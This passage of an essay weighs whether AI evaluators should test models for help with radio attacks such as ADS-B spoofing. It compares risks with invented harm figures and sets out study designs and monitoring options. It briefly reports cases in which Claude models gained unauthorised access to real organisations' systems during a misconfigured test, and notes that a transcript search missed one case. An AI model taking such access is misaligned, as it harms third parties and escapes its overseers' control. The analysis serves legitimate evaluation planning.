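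The method would also need changes before it could rank radio attacks. Its stages include installing software on the victim's system and controlling it remotely, which don't apply when an attacker only transmits radio signals. It also measures difficulty in time and money, which leaves out the risk of arrest.

The paper's scores are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, solved 11 of the 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hardest, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That conclusion would not hold for the best models of late 2026. The idea of testing the stage that takes attackers the most resources has held up much better.

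### A rule for ranking

One way to compare different kinds of attack is to estimate how much harm AI adds to each in a year:

expected added harm = attempts × rise in success probability × harm per success

The middle term comes from the earlier model of a radio attack, which multiplies probabilities to get an attacker's chance of success. In that model, AI raises the chance from 0.25% to 2%, an increase of 0.0175. All the figures in the table, including these, are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

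| Kind of attack | Attempts a year | Rise in success probability | Harm per success | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio attacks | 20 | 0.0175 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Software intrusions | 1,000 | 0.02 | 2 | 40 |
| Radio attacks, if a success does far more harm | 20 | 0.0175 | 200 | 70 |

Software ranks far ahead in the first comparison because there are 50 times as many software attempts as radio attempts, even though each successful radio attack does five times as much harm. If the harm per radio success is 200 instead of 10, the order reverses. The two are equal at about 114, since 20 × 0.0175 × 114 is roughly 40.

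A rare disaster can dominate the average harm per success. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful radio attacks cause delays that count as 10 units of harm each, and the other causes a crash. The average reaches 114 units only if the crash counts as about 10,400. The ranking may therefore depend on the share of successful attacks that end in disaster and the weight people give to a disaster, and nobody knows either number well.

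The record of spoofing near the wars gives a rough limit on the first of these. At the daily rate that Felux and colleagues found, spoofing affected about 120,000 flights in four months of 2024, apparently without causing a crash. Statisticians take 3/*n* as a rough upper limit on the probability of an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials. That gives a limit of one in 40,000 per flight, though flights in one region are not really independent trials. Most of the signals were probably meant for drones, so the limit is a fair guide to accidental harm to airliners but not to what a determined attacker might achieve.

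The rule also treats the number of attempts as fixed. If AI raises it from *N*₀ to *N*₁ and changes the chance of success from *P*₀ to *P*₁, the added harm is (*N*₁*P*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀) × *H*, where *H* is the harm per success. If radio attempts go from 20 to 60 a year, the 3.5 in the table becomes (60 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.0025) × 10, or 11.5. Software intrusions need the same correction, and their number of attempts could grow much more.

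The result is only a rough guide. If each of the three inputs for radio could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be between 0.13 and 95. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows where people disagree. Two people who agree on the number of attempts and the rise in success may differ only about how bad the worst case is, and testing an AI model will not settle that.

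### When a result would change a decision

A large expected harm justifies a test only if some possible result would change what somebody does. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's biological tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's newest models. Mowshowitz argues that scores rise with each model and Anthropic decides whether they are high enough to cross its next threshold, but outsiders cannot tell what score would be. A radio test would invite the same complaint unless its threshold were fixed in advance.

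AI companies have the clearest decision to make, because they already filter dangerous requests about hacking and could extend the filters to radio. At Anthropic, a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of a cyber-related request, and a second model then helps determine whether to block the exchange. The company accepts that these filters also block some harmless work. Filters for radio would block more of it, because lawful requests are hard to tell from a forger's. A company would want good evidence of a danger before accepting that, so a test could determine whether it extends the filters.

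Filters on commercial models don't affect downloaded ones, though. If novices can get the same help from a downloaded model, the filters achieve little, and so does a test whose only use is to decide whether to add them.

Governments have less to learn from such a test. They already have good reason to pay for better monitoring, working ground beacons and trained crews, because armed forces disturb thousands of flights without help from a chatbot. A finding that AI helps amateurs would only strengthen the case for these measures, but it might affect how soon governments introduce authentication, which is expensive enough for them to postpone for years.

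### The case for testing radio skills

The best argument for testing these attacks early is that the systems take so long to repair. When OpenAI's model found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports, according to Bot Mutiny. ADS-B can't be fixed that quickly, and replacing it would take ten or twenty years. A warning that came with the first attacks would be useful for a browser but far too late for ADS-B. Evaluators therefore have a reason to look further ahead for radio attacks than for software attacks, even if radio attacks are less dangerous now.

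Models are also getting better at the engineering. The antenna that Claude Fable 5 designed existed only in simulation, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. That result came from the company's own testing, so it is a poor guide to what a novice could do at home, but it weakens the objection that AI's engineering skill is limited to simulation.

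Severity also affects the ranking. A break-in usually leads to the loss of money or data, while a false position can, at worst, contribute to a crash. Software attacks can kill too, for instance by shutting down a hospital. But as the calculation above shows, a small chance of a very bad outcome can easily reverse the ranking.

Finally, evaluators know so little about radio that a first test would probably be informative. They would learn almost nothing from another software test on which every leading model scores 98%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first radio test leads to measures that remove a tenth of the added harm from radio attacks, while one more software test leads to measures that remove half a percent of the added harm from intrusions. The radio test then prevents 0.35 units of harm and the software test 0.2, although software intrusions add eleven times as much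 harm overall. This supports a small radio effort but not a large one, since the second and third radio tests would be less informative than the first.

### The case against

Sceptics can answer that a radio test would measure the wrong thing. If equipment, distance and fear of arrest stop nearly everybody, a model's score on radio tasks could rise from 0 to 80% without leading to any more attacks. Published spoofing software lowered the skill barrier in 2015, and no visible wave of amateur attacks followed. This objection is much weaker for software tests, because a hacker with the skill and a computer has most of what an intrusion needs.

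This is a good reason not to treat a score on a radio evaluation as a forecast of attacks, but a weaker reason to skip the evaluation, because nobody knows how much a lack of knowledge holds back people who can't program.

Testing could also spread dangerous information. A direct test of whether a model can help someone forge ADS-B messages would need a list of what a correct answer contains, and the model's successful answers would be instructions. Someone could steal either one or publish it carelessly. Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. The same secrecy would reduce leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test's quality. Lawful radio tasks avoid most of this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer them.

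Tests sometimes go wrong as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. A mistake in a radio test would affect whoever was within range, and if the signal were a forged position report, the consequences could be worse than those of unauthorised access to a website.

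The last objection is that few people can build a sound radio test, and some of them could instead work on software tests or on defending airports and ports. On the first set of invented numbers, cutting the added harm from software intrusions by 1% is worth 0.4 units, while the same percentage cut for radio attacks is worth 0.035. If those figures are roughly right, work on the radio test should wait until the software tests have improved, unless the radio test is very cheap.

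### Four ways to spend the money

Cost and usefulness vary so much that "should evaluators test radio?" is too coarse a question. The main options are below.

| Option | Cost | What it would reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful radio tasks as a proxy | Low after the first setup, repeatable for every new model | Whether general models are getting better at making radio equipment work | Whether novices benefit, and whether anyone wants to attack |
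| Uplift study on lawful tasks | High: perhaps hundreds of volunteers, with supervision and laboratory space | How much a model helps people of a given skill | Access, fear of arrest and intent |
| Incident monitoring | Moderate, but permanent | How many disturbances occur, where, and sometimes who caused them | Whether AI played a part, unless investigators find the sender |
| Better defences | Modest for training and detection software, billions for new equipment across fleets | Almost nothing about AI | How large the added risk from AI was |

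Proxy tasks are the easiest way to learn something about AI itself. RadioBench already exists, so part of the initial work is done, and its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth tasks are ordinary engineering that researchers can publish. Evaluators should run the tasks on the strongest models and track how often a general coding agent succeeds without specialists' help. That rate was at most 2% on the standard signal tasks, and a large rise would mean that users no longer need a purpose-built system to get a working signal. Skill at Wi-Fi may not carry over fully to other systems, so the tasks are better for measuring the direction of change than the level of danger.

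An uplift study comes closer to the question that matters, but it can easily be too small. By the usual formula, a study needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. If AI raises success from 20% to 40%, this gives about 80 people per group. If it raises success from 5% to 10%, also a doubling, it gives about 430. By this measure the biology trial, with success rates near 5%, was far too small. A radio study would do better with a lawful task of medium difficulty, one that a fair number of unaided people can finish, and with separate groups for complete beginners and for programmers new to radio. Even then, the models would probably be out of date by the time the results appeared.

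Monitoring can measure the number of attempts, the term in the ranking rule that no test of a model can measure. It would have to record failures as well as successes, because successes are too rare to show a change quickly. With the invented figures, successful radio attacks would go from one in 20 years to one in two and a half years, and it would take a decade or more to be confident of the change. A rise in attempts from 20 to 60 a year would be obvious within a year or so, if the monitors noticed most of them. Monitoring would also detect military and accidental interference, so it is worth paying for even if AI turns out to make no difference.

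Defences reduce harm even if nobody understands the cause, whereas a test reduces harm only if people act on the result. If better checks cut the chance of a successful attack by a factor of ten, both with and without AI, the added harm from radio attacks falls from 3.5 units to 0.35.

Monitoring and the cheaper defences should therefore come first. Proxy tasks are cheap enough that AI developers could reasonably add them to the tests they already run on each new model, without moving many people away from software work. An uplift study is worth paying for only if the proxies or the incident record raise concern, for example if ordinary coding agents start producing decodable signals in a quarter or half of the tasks. Developers should choose that threshold before they run the test and say what they will do if a model reaches it.
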